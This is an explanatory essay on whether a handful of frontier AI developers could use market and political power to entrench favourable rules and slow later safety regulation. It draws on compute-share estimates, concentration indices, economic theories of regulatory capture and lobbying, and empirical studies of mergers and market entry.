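# Can firms with concentrated AI capabilities entrench themselves and slow later safety progress?

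## What would entrenchment mean, and is AI concentrated enough for it?

A small number of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They also employ many of the people who understand those systems best, and they help write the laws and technical standards they will have to follow. Such firms might entrench themselves by establishing rules and habits that suit them now, making stricter safety requirements harder to adopt later, when the systems are more powerful and people may know more about controlling them.

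A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The five developers with the most computing power are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and SpaceXAI, which began in 2023 as Elon Musk's xAI and now belongs to SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team are not far behind and compete mostly with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

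Some firms sell AI developers *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts the industry's business relationships into layers that include capital, hardware, infrastructure, data, research and models. Some companies work in nearly all of them. Nvidia designs most of the chips and also invests in developers. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave are OpenAI's main suppliers of compute, and Amazon and Google are Anthropic's, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that by late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI, and that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had both bought into Anthropic. Google therefore competes with a developer that it also supplies and invests in.

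### What would count as entrenchment

*Entrenchment* means that others would find it hard to change a firm's position or the rules and practices that suit it. The definition applies whether or not the thing that lasts is good. For example, few people who worry about AI developers would object to a strict safety law that later governments could not easily repeal.

*Regulatory capture* does carry a judgement. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. A good law that industry helped to shape is therefore not capture, and neither is a bad law that industry had no part in. Capture can produce either burdensome or weak regulation. In the older version of the idea, an *incumbent* (a firm already established in a market) asks for burdensome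 rules, such as a licence, because they act as an *entry barrier*, an obstacle that keeps newcomers out. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared a different version, in which industry gets weak rules or none, though most of them did not think US policy had reached that state.

People arguing about AI companies tend to conflate a firm keeping its market lead, a firm keeping favourable rules, and safety practice failing to improve. Each can happen without the others. A developer might hold its lead for a decade because it builds better models, even as the law around it tightens every year. A lenient rule might outlast the lead of the company that asked for it and benefit a newcomer instead. Safety practice might stall through no fault of the rules, because nobody has invented anything better or because developers in a tight race cut corners. A company's continued lead or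 poor safety work is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment.

### The chain the hypothesis needs

For concentrated AI capability to slow later safety progress, four things have to be true:

1. Capability stays concentrated in a few firms.
2. That concentration gives those firms political influence.
3. They use the influence to obtain rules or practices that are hard to change.
4. Those rules or practices hold back safety measures that governments or firms would otherwise adopt.

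The first claim would be supported if the same few firms led year after year, their share of the scarce inputs grew, and well-funded newcomers still failed to catch up. Frequent turnover among the leading firms would count against it, as would leads that last a few months and earn nothing.

The claim that concentration increases political influence requires evidence that a few big firms get more from government than many smaller firms would with the same total business. Lobbying by large companies isn't enough evidence, since dentists, farmers and car dealers also lobby, and their industries have thousands of firms. If industries with many firms do just as well through trade associations, concentration gives firms no extra influence.

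Whether AI rules become hard to change depends more on the details of the law than on its general tone. A federal act that forbids states from passing stricter rules, or an exemption for products already on sale, makes it harder to tighten the rules later. A record of legislatures promptly amending their AI laws over the objections of the largest developers would be strong evidence against this kind of entrenchment. The economist Mancur Olson thought that as organised interests accumulate, they slow a whole society's ability to change, which he called *institutional sclerosis*. The claim about AI is narrower and so easier to check.

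The last claim is the hardest to test, because it concerns something that did not happen. Testing it would require finding a specific safety measure that was technically ready and had real support, then tracing its failure to a specific rule or established practice. Places without that rule should have adopted the measure sooner. If they did not, the obstacle was probably something else. Concentration may also help safety. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) suggested that a concentrated market might lead to regulatory capture, but might also let producers take fuller account of safety risks because they would feel less pressure to release early.

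A chain of claims like this is less likely to be true than any single claim in it. If each of the four claims had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are only illustrative, but they are a reason to distrust arguments that establish one step carefully and assume the rest. Refuting the chain, however, would not show that AI safety rules will keep improving, since a crowded industry can also resist regulation.

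### How concentrated is the frontier?

Compute is the best place to start, because developers need it and cannot fake it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute the five largest American developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would match the computing power of a mixed fleet of chips.

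| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
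| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

Developers rarely disclose what chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) bases its estimates on electrical capacity and spending. It describes the Google and Meta figures as especially uncertain, because both parent companies use their chips for much else. The estimates leave out Chinese developers, which probably have far less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

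That table shows no runaway leader. The top two intervals overlap almost entirely, and the fifth-placed firm has more than a third as much compute as the first. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five firms' combined share of the world's AI compute at probably under half at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10 to 15 per cent. Compute outside the five firms runs advertising and content recommendation, smaller language models, and systems for images, biology and robotics.

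In principle, a new competitor could draw on that remainder. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. (*Hyperscalers* are companies that run the largest data centres.) Google alone held about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, as Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reported, and about three quarters of that was on chips it designed itself. Two of the five have their own frontier laboratories and the other three rent to OpenAI or Anthropic, so a newcomer would have to rent from a rival or from a rival's main supplier.

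So far the owners of compute have been willing to rent it out. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI would not have agreed to this if it were set on denying a competitor compute. But the leading developers' share of compute is likely to rise. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Epoch presents this as arithmetic, not a forecast, and doubts that spending can keep growing that fast, since investment in AI data centres and chips was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

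A different measure shows less concentration in the model market and much more among its suppliers. Antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. Ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000, and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. Use of frontier models scored near 1,150, about the same as a market of nine equal firms, and cloud computing scored 1,410. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need scored 4,174, and advanced chip packaging scored 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced circuits scored 10,000, because one company makes them all. Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry.

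That correction is fair if the worry is a shortage of chips, but less convincing if the worry is who shapes the rules for the most capable models. Akimitsu argues that the index is informative only if the market excludes products that buyers cannot easily substitute. The figure of 1,150 covers about a dozen providers, most of which are not substitutes for a task that only the newest models can do. Applying the same formula to the median compute of the five developers in the table gives about 2,200, equivalent to four and a half firms of equal size. This overstates concentration because it ignores all other providers. The true figure for frontier capability is probably between the two, around the threshold the agencies use.

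### Why the market might narrow further

The economic case for expecting concentration rests on costs. A *foundation model* (a large model that developers train once and then adapt to many uses) is very expensive to train and fairly cheap to run. If training costs F and each of q uses costs c, the average cost per use is F/q + c. This falls as q grows, so the developer with the most customers can charge the least and still break even. Korinek and Vipra add economies of scope, since one model can check computer code, plan holidays and edit prose, which spreads F across many industries.

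Newcomers also have to pay a premium to lure away skilled researchers, who want to work where the compute is. Useful data is getting harder to collect too. By 2024, 79 per cent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Companies with their own stores of email, video and social media posts are less affected.

F is also rising quickly. Training costs for frontier models have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and training compute about fivefold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If F rises while the market stays the same size, the market can support fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra recognized this effect but did not predict the outcome, because the market was also growing and they could not tell whether it or F would grow faster.

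Two more years of data suggest that demand has so far grown fast enough to pay for several developers at once. Anthropic, the extreme case, grew its revenue about tenfold in 2025, and its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. That growth doesn't show that it is profitable, since its spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue growth slows before growth in training costs does, the pressure on developers to merge or drop out will return.

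Korinek and Vipra also considered whether the AI market might *tip* from many competitors to one or two, as search engines and social networks did. AI users are also slow to switch, but ChatGPT does not get much better for one person when a friend joins, so the network effects that concentrated the social media market are weak here. They instead describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with a better internal model can use it to write code and do research, build the next model sooner, and widen its lead. This is the most serious of the tipping arguments because it does not depend on customers. It holds only if further progress does not become harder faster than the models improve, and if rivals do not have nearly equal tools.

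### The record of newcomers

Predictions of monopoly have not held up well so far. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead, Vipra and Korinek wrote that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, meaning that a single firm could serve it more cheaply than several. Fourteen months later they revised the paper and reported "fierce competition". By then, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The top model led the second by 37 points, which under the ranking's formula gave it about a 55 per cent chance of winning any one comparison between them. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months.

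xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. For Korinek and Vipra this showed how open the frontier was to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", and the condition deserves more attention than it usually gets. Musk could meet it. Meta could too. Its first Llama model, in February 2023, was clearly below the frontier, and giving it away was, in the two economists' view, the only way for the company to matter. In late 2025 Meta turned to frontier AI in earnest, offering researchers enormous pay packages, and by the end of that year it had around a million H100-equivalents at work. Its Hyperion data centre should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, more than twice the size of today's largest. That puts Meta back in the front rank for resources, though in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up in frontier AI.

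Smaller companies had a harder time. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. All three start-ups had raised money to build foundation models.

In 2023 the leading commercial developers were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In late 2024 the top four were those three and xAI. At the end of 2025 the top five developers by compute were those four and Meta. These lists measure somewhat different things, but in over two years the group gained two members and lost none, and both newcomers had enormous wealth behind them. No single firm looks entrenched, because places within the group change often, but membership of the group looks much more secure.

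### How yesterday's capability spreads

However, AI prices have fallen sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, or standard tests, in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 47 per cent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The full report behind the estimate, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers the period since 2023.

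The exact rate of decline is uncertain, though no estimate is near zero. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, estimates that the cost falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work, and investors may be subsidizing some of the decline, since Korinek and Vipra noted signs in 2024 that developers were selling below cost.

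The best free, open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, and larger ones trail by less. Epoch AI concluded that a developer has to keep improving its models' capabilities to hold a commercial advantage for long.

The frontier can stay in a few companies' hands even as older capabilities become much cheaper, because using a model and training one follow different price trends. The price of using a given capability falls about 13-fold a year, while the price of training a frontier model rises about 3.5-fold a year. A company that waits a year can use the same capability for about a thirteenth of the earlier price, but waiting doesn't bring it closer to the frontier.

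The timing of the price cuts fits this account. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, by 75-fold a year, and that two years later they fall by 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competition and better technology remove it. Economists call this premium a *rent*, meaning profit above what a firm would earn under full competition. If they are right, rents in this industry exist mainly at the frontier and do not last, and a developer can keep collecting them only by paying for the next, larger training run, which few can afford.

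AI can also get cheaper while only a few companies sell it. The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models are becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Both models in the science example came from OpenAI, so a customer who paid 725 times less in 2026 than in 2025 might well have been paying the same company.

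Dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the newest models, and safety rules for those models bind only the handful of firms that can train them. Those firms also know the most about what the models can do when a legislature has to decide on the rules. The spread of older capabilities doesn't increase the number of these firms, but it shortens the time in which a weak rule affects only a few companies, because within a year or so the same capability may be running on hardware that no frontier developer controls.

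Frontier AI capability is concentrated enough to make the hypothesis worth testing further, if it concerns a group of about five firms rather than a single dominant one. These firms would have to agree in order to act together, and a rule that suits one may well hurt another because their businesses differ. For example, Meta has given models away while OpenAI sells access to its models, and Anthropic rents chips, partly from Google, which owns its own.

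## Why would market power turn into political power?

Most theories of business influence start from the difference in numbers between companies and the people they affect. Five companies with different businesses may struggle to agree on what to ask of a government, but their customers and the people a faulty AI system might harm would find it far harder, because there are many millions of them and few have much reason to take part.

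### Why small groups organise more easily

Economists and political scientists often assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. Mancur Olson attacked this assumption in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). *Collective Action* (Olson 2008), a shorter account of the theory, gives the example of a farmer whose crop would sell for more under a tariff. If the tariff passes, he gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A purely self-interested farmer therefore keeps his money. When enough farmers do the same, nobody lobbies, and none of them gets the tariff they all wanted. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

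The problem is smaller in smaller groups. One of two equal firms gets half of whatever its lobbying wins, while one of a million gets a millionth. Two firms can also watch each other and bargain. Large groups usually need what Olson called *selective incentives*, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. For instance, medical associations offer their members journals, referrals and insurance, and some unions make membership a condition of employment. Firms hoping to enter an industry rarely have such incentives, so they are badly placed to fight the barriers that keep them out.

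Suppose a favourable rule is worth $100 million to an industry and takes a $30 million campaign to obtain. If the industry has five equal firms, each would gain $20 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. With two equal firms, each would gain $50 million, so either would pay. If the rule also costs 60 million customers $2 each, they lose $120 million in total, more than the industry gains, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save $2.

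Any two of the five firms could still split the bill and each come out $5 million ahead. If the firms were unequal and one stood to receive 40 per cent of the gain, it would pay the whole bill itself and let the others benefit for free, which Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small". His theory therefore gives a good reason to expect AI developers to be better organised than the public, but a weaker reason to expect five developers to have more influence than fifteen.

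Group size may not affect collective action as Olson thought. In *Paradox of Group Size* (2014), the sociologist Pamela Oliver cites research in which larger groups acted together more readily, and finds this unsurprising because they have more resources and more possible contributors. US trucking, for example, was a scattered industry with a great deal of power. In the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), the economist Sam Peltzman recalls working on a White House plan in 1970–71 to let truckers and railways compete more freely. The Republican leader in the House of Representatives killed it, explaining that most of the 435 members had a few truckers and a branch of the truckers' union in their districts. Frontier developers have no comparable body of voters, so they have to rely more on money and expertise.

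### What an industry wants from the state

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, obtains its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Economists had until then mostly seen regulation as a remedy for markets that worked badly. In Stigler's account, a political party needs votes and money, and an industry can help with both in return for the regulation it wants.

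Stigler's best evidence concerns the favours industries ask for. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry instead. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

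Stigler was much more tentative about concentration, calling it only a plausible conjecture that a concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. He also noticed that politics can favour small firms. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

The law professor Cary Coglianese, writing in ProMarket, names overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Peltzman agrees that Stigler's theory does a poor job of explaining why regulation begins. Industries have often fought new rules, including the New Deal labour laws and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s. Once a rule exists, however, the firms it covers usually have a large say in how it works. They learn how to deal with a particular agency, and a reform would make that knowledge worthless, so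 a company may end up defending a rule it once opposed. Much AI law is new, so a developer's opposition to a bill is a poor guide to how it will treat the resulting law ten years later.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed US regulations for part of the 1970s, he expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some were afraid that he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains their behaviour using laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

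Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation needs both sincere advocates and firms that will profit from it. The advocates give politicians a respectable reason to pass the rule, and the firms help pay for the politics. The advocates also monitor enforcement, so the firms don't have to.

The two groups may care about different parts of the same rule. Bootleggers wanted to stop legal sales on Sundays, not drinking itself. Similarly, the 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power station in the United States to install scrubbers, expensive equipment for cleaning the smoke, even if the station burned clean coal. This pleased most environmental groups. It also pleased eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because a station that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to choose cleaner western coal. A limit on emissions would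 have let each station choose the cheapest way to meet it. Yandle treats equipment requirements, and stricter rules for new plants than for old ones, as clues to such an alliance.

A useful safety rule can also favour big companies even if nobody planned it. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises Peltzman's example, the requirement to prove that a new drug is safe and effective. This requirement may well protect patients, but large drug companies can bear the cost far more easily than small ones.

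The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to public regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers, though it accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. The comparison proves less than it seems to, because if a danger is real, sincere advocates and a responsible developer should both support a rule against it, and the rule will probably burden small firms. The theory also fits nearly every popular regulation, so it can't be used to identify the bad ones. Yandle himself remarked that once he had explained it, bootleggers and Baptists seemed to be everywhere.

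When an established firm wants a particular detail in a safety rule, it is useful to ask whether that detail would improve safety. Any capable developer could try to meet a rule that models must resist a specified kind of misuse, but a rule that models must pass one company's own test would help that company and might do nothing for safety.

### How competition eats up a favour

In Olson's account, firms fail to lobby because each hopes that another will pay. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) adds another reason, called *rent dissipation*. Firms that win a favour may then compete away its value, as each cuts its price to take business from the others and customers end up with much of the gain.

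In the earlier example, suppose that price competition makes five firms pass 80 per cent of the gain to customers, while two firms compete less and pass on only 20 per cent.

| Industry | Gain the firms keep | Gain per firm | Would one firm pay $30m alone? | Is the campaign worthwhile for the industry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms, nothing passed on | $100m | $20m | No | Yes |
| Two firms, nothing passed on | $100m | $50m | Yes | Yes |
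| Five firms, 80% passed on | $20m | $4m | No | No |
| Two firms, 20% passed on | $80m | $40m | Yes | Yes |

A trade association could solve the free-rider problem by making every member pay, but it could not solve rent dissipation. Five firms that together keep only $20 million have no reason to spend $30 million, even if they cooperate perfectly. Cowgill and colleagues point out that free riding affects many kinds of political action, but only businesses compete away their gains through prices.

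The percentages in the table are invented, and they exaggerate the effect. In the economists' own model, two firms choose how much to sell, and the market price is A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, R is the value of the government's favour and Q is total output. Each unit costs 1 to make. Together the two firms earn 2(A + R − 1)²/9, which is eight ninths of the (A + R − 1)²/4 that a monopolist would earn. Extending the formula to n equal firms gives a share of 4n/(n + 1)², which is 56 per cent for five firms and 33 per cent for ten. Two firms therefore keep 1.6 times as much as five, whereas in the table they keep four times as much. Firms selling nearly identical products might undercut each other more fiercely than this model allows.

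The model also has a policymaker who would rather grant no favour. The policymaker loses wR²/2 by granting a favour of size R, where w measures how much the policymaker minds, and the firms' lobbying has to offset that loss. If A is 11 and w is 1, two competing firms obtain a favour of 8 and spend 32 on lobbying. If they merge, they obtain a favour of 10 and spend 50. The merged firm lobbies harder because it keeps more of what it wins, even if it is no bigger than the two firms combined. A larger payoff can also justify the fixed cost of setting up a lobbying office. In US data, Cowgill and colleagues found that lobbying rose after mergers.

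For AI, this suggests that losing one or two leading developers would matter more than gaining a dozen small ones. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), which uses a similar model to study how AI profits might fund public benefits, finds that most of the change comes from moving from monopoly to a small group of firms, and that going from ten firms to twenty-five makes much less difference.

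Falling AI prices are weak evidence of rent dissipation, since better chips and software would lower prices even without much competition. The R Street Institute argues that competition gives large developers a stronger motive to seek protection. This is compatible with rent dissipation, because competition among five firms reduces the value of a favour they all share, such as a tax break, but makes a rule that shuts out one of them more valuable to the other four.

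### A feedback loop with a limit

The economist Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm with market power has more means and more reason to seek political influence. If the firm can use that influence to remove a rival, its market power and political power can increase each other. Akimitsu cites this loop as a reason to treat concentration in the AI supply chain as more than a question of prices.

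Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, turned the loop into a formal model and found that it has a limit. The model has two firms, one technically ahead of the other, and a policymaker who wants a share of the profits. In each period:

1. The leader decides whether to pay for a technical improvement.
2. The policymaker decides whether to impose a minimum standard that only the leader can meet.
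3. With the standard in place, the leader has a monopoly and pays the policymaker a fixed share of what protection is worth, meaning its monopoly profit minus the profit it would make in competition.
4. Without the standard, the firms compete and the follower catches up by one step, because imitating is easier than inventing.

A firm with an early technical lead wins political protection, which keeps the follower from catching up, as in Zingales's loop. But technical superiority and political protection are substitutes. A leader that is far ahead would do well even in open competition, so it gains less from protection and pays less for it. The policymaker then has a reason to let the follower compete again, since a stronger rival will make protection more valuable to the leader. Callander and colleagues call this "managed competition".

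In an invented example, the leading firm earns 100 with protection and 72 without it. Protection is therefore worth 28, of which the policymaker takes a quarter, or 7, leaving the firm with 93. Another technical improvement would cost 8 and raise the firm's profit to 112 with protection or 88 without. If protection were sure to continue, the firm would make the improvement, because it would keep 98 instead of 93 after paying the policymaker 6 and spending 8 on the improvement.

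The policymaker, however, would now receive 6 instead of 7. Suppose a period of competition would let the follower catch up enough to make protection worth 32, which would bring the policymaker 8. A patient policymaker withdraws protection and waits. The leader expects this, so it compares its current 93 with the 80 it would have after paying for the improvement and losing protection, and decides not to innovate.

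Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that competition encourages innovation, because a firm that improves its product can take customers from a rival. In this model an improvement brings the rival back, so Callander and colleagues call the result a "reverse Arrow effect". The industry ends up with a protected leader, and its technology stops improving at a level no higher, and typically lower, than it would have reached if the policymaker had always protected the leader.

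The outcome changes if the shut-out rival would eventually leave the market for good. The policymaker then has to allow some competition from time to time, or there will be no rival left to protect the leader from. Technology advances further than it would under ordinary competition between two firms. The industry still ends as a monopoly, and the winner is highly capable and no longer needs protection. But political favours helped it when the race was close, so a dominant firm's modest lobbying today is poor evidence that politics played no part in its rise.

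In an interview with Simmons (2023), Sugaya cited AT&T as a real case of government supporting a dominant firm. Regulation in 1913 effectively created a telephone monopoly that lasted about 70 years. The example illustrates protection better than the limit. The model's results also depend heavily on the policymaker's motives. They hold if the policymaker cares a little about consumers, but a policymaker who cared only about public welfare and could not make binding promises would never protect the leader.

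### How well do the assumptions fit AI?

Neither formal model includes safety. The firms want profit, and the favour they seek is protection from competitors. In the model by Callander and colleagues, that favour is a demanding standard, so a powerful AI developer that behaved like the model's leading firm would ask for stricter rules, which might improve safety for a while. Explaining weak safety rules requires another motive, such as avoiding the cost and delay of safety work.

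Competition that erodes firms' excess profits, known as rent dissipation, can weaken their motive to fight some rules. If a rule added the same cost to every use of every developer's model, competing firms would pass much of it on to customers and have less reason to fight it. A one-off cost, such as months of testing before a release, is harder to pass on, and the delay might let a rival the law doesn't cover get ahead. This suggests that developers would resist rules that slow releases or bind only some firms more than rules that raise everyone's running costs.

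The prediction of technical stagnation does not fit the AI industry so far. None of the five large American developers has a standard that keeps out the other four, and they keep spending more on training. A similar incentive might still affect safety research. If regulators required every developer to match the best safety method anyone had demonstrated, a developer might prefer not to demonstrate a costly one. This is only an analogy, and the model is not evidence for it.

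Disagreement among developers is a bigger problem for the simpler theories, which assume that every firm in an industry wants the same rule. In a 2023 version of the model by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, firms could also seek favours that helped them at a rival's expense. A merger might then reduce total lobbying, because the two firms would no longer lobby against each other. Total spending on AI lobbying could therefore be a misleading measure of the industry's power. A merged firm might get the rules it wants while spending less than five developers whose efforts largely cancel out.

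Developers also face other organised groups. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture by AI firms is far from the only danger for a central AI regulator, since AI that can do much of people's knowledge work would threaten many established interests. Stigler found that opponents mattered in occupational licensing. Occupations whose members mostly worked for businesses were less likely to be licensed, because employers had a reason to oppose it. Veterinary surgeons, whose customers were mainly livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with many livestock.

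Large companies that buy AI services could likewise fight a rule that protected a few developers and raised prices. They have less reason to fight a weak safety rule, especially if most of the harm would fall on other people. Those people are scattered, and most will not know in advance that they are at risk, so they fit Olson's description of a group that does not organise. Advocacy groups can speak for them, but under his theory, developers are still more likely to get lax rules than rules that raise their customers' costs.

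Firms may gain political influence without much lobbying. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, resources are concentrated and industry knows much more than its regulators, with AI a prime example. Officials who cannot judge a technical claim may defer to the company that made it, even when nobody has behaved corruptly. The formal models leave this out because they assume policymakers already know what each rule will do.

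## Does lobbying by large firms keep out rivals and change the rules?

If the theories are right, a firm that gains market power should spend more on politics, and the spending should keep rivals out or change the law in its favour. Researchers have tested these predictions on the US economy, American energy policy, Italian companies and European websites. None of these studies concerns AI, and most test only one prediction.

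### Do firms lobby more after they merge?

Industries differ in many ways besides concentration, so comparing concentrated industries with unconcentrated ones is a poor test of how concentration affects lobbying. Defence contractors, for example, would lobby the government however many of them there were, since it is their main customer. A merger is more informative because it changes concentration on a known date. Cowgill and colleagues therefore followed companies registered with the US stock market regulator from 1999 to 2017. They treated companies that later merged as a single unit from the start, so that adding their lobbying budgets would not look like growth.

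After the average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or 15 to 35 per cent of what merging firms typically spent. It rose more when the firms were large and when they came from the same industry. The latter result fits the idea of rent dissipation, since a merger between firms in different industries does little to soften competition in either one. Spending by trade associations rose too. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, and the increase was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

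Some of the new lobbying came from companies that had never lobbied before. Only 8 per cent of the firms lobbied at the beginning of the period. A merger raised a company's chance of setting up its first in-house lobbying team by about two percentage points. Companies that had set one up lobbied in 87 per cent of the remaining half-years.

However, a company that expects a political fight might merge and lobby for the same reason. To address this, Cowgill and colleagues compared each group of firms before and after its merger, controlling for characteristics that change slowly. They also compared firms that were more and less exposed to national merger waves, periods when mergers become common across the economy. No company's political plans can cause such a wave. Both methods gave similar answers, and they found little sign that companies had lobbied more beforehand to get the merger approved.

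The evidence is less clear for whole industries. As Cowgill and colleagues acknowledge, the political scientists McCarty and Shahshahani found no strong relationship in 2023 between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Both findings can be true, since a merger may increase one company's lobbying even if other factors explain most of the differences between industries. The merger study found higher lobbying spending, but it doesn't show that the merged companies got the policies they wanted.

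### Did profitable industries stop attracting newcomers?

In a competitive economy, high profits attract new firms. *The Failure of Free Entry* (Gutiérrez and Philippon, 2019) tests whether this still happens in the United States. It measures the opportunity in each industry with *Tobin's q*, the market value of a company divided by the value of its assets. If investors will pay $1.50 for each dollar of a company's assets, its q is 1.5, and building a similar company looks profitable.

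For each industry, the two economists took the median q and checked how fast the number of firms grew over the next two years. They call the strength of the link between q and this growth the elasticity of entry. An elasticity of 0.4 means that if an industry's q rises by 0.1, growth in its number of firms will be 4 per cent higher, on their standardised scale, than in other industries.

The elasticity fell from 0.39 in 1974–1998 to 0.06 in 1999–2016, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In manufacturing it fell from 0.44 to 0.27, while in services the relationship disappeared. A shortage of entrepreneurs would not explain this, because the remaining entrepreneurs should still have picked the most promising industries. The financial crisis would not explain it either, since the drop came years before 2008.

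One possible cause is technology that favours large companies. Gutiérrez and Philippon estimated *returns to scale*, which measure how much output grows when a firm increases all its inputs, and found almost no change, from 0.78 before 2000 to 0.80 afterwards. They concluded that entry costs were a better explanation. When demand for a product rises, established companies become more valuable and newcomers arrive, so q and entry rise together. A new licensing requirement that makes entry expensive also raises the value of established companies, but it keeps newcomers out, so the relationship between q and entry weakens as entry costs change more often.

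They measured regulation with RegData, which counts words such as "shall" and "must" in US federal regulations and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage affects. Entry followed q less closely where regulation was heavier. Within the same industry, regulation also hurt small firms more than large ones. The economists estimated that doubling regulation lowered annual growth in the number of small firms by 2.5 per cent compared with large ones. Small firms also did worse in industries that lobbied more, and worse still where regulation was heavy too.

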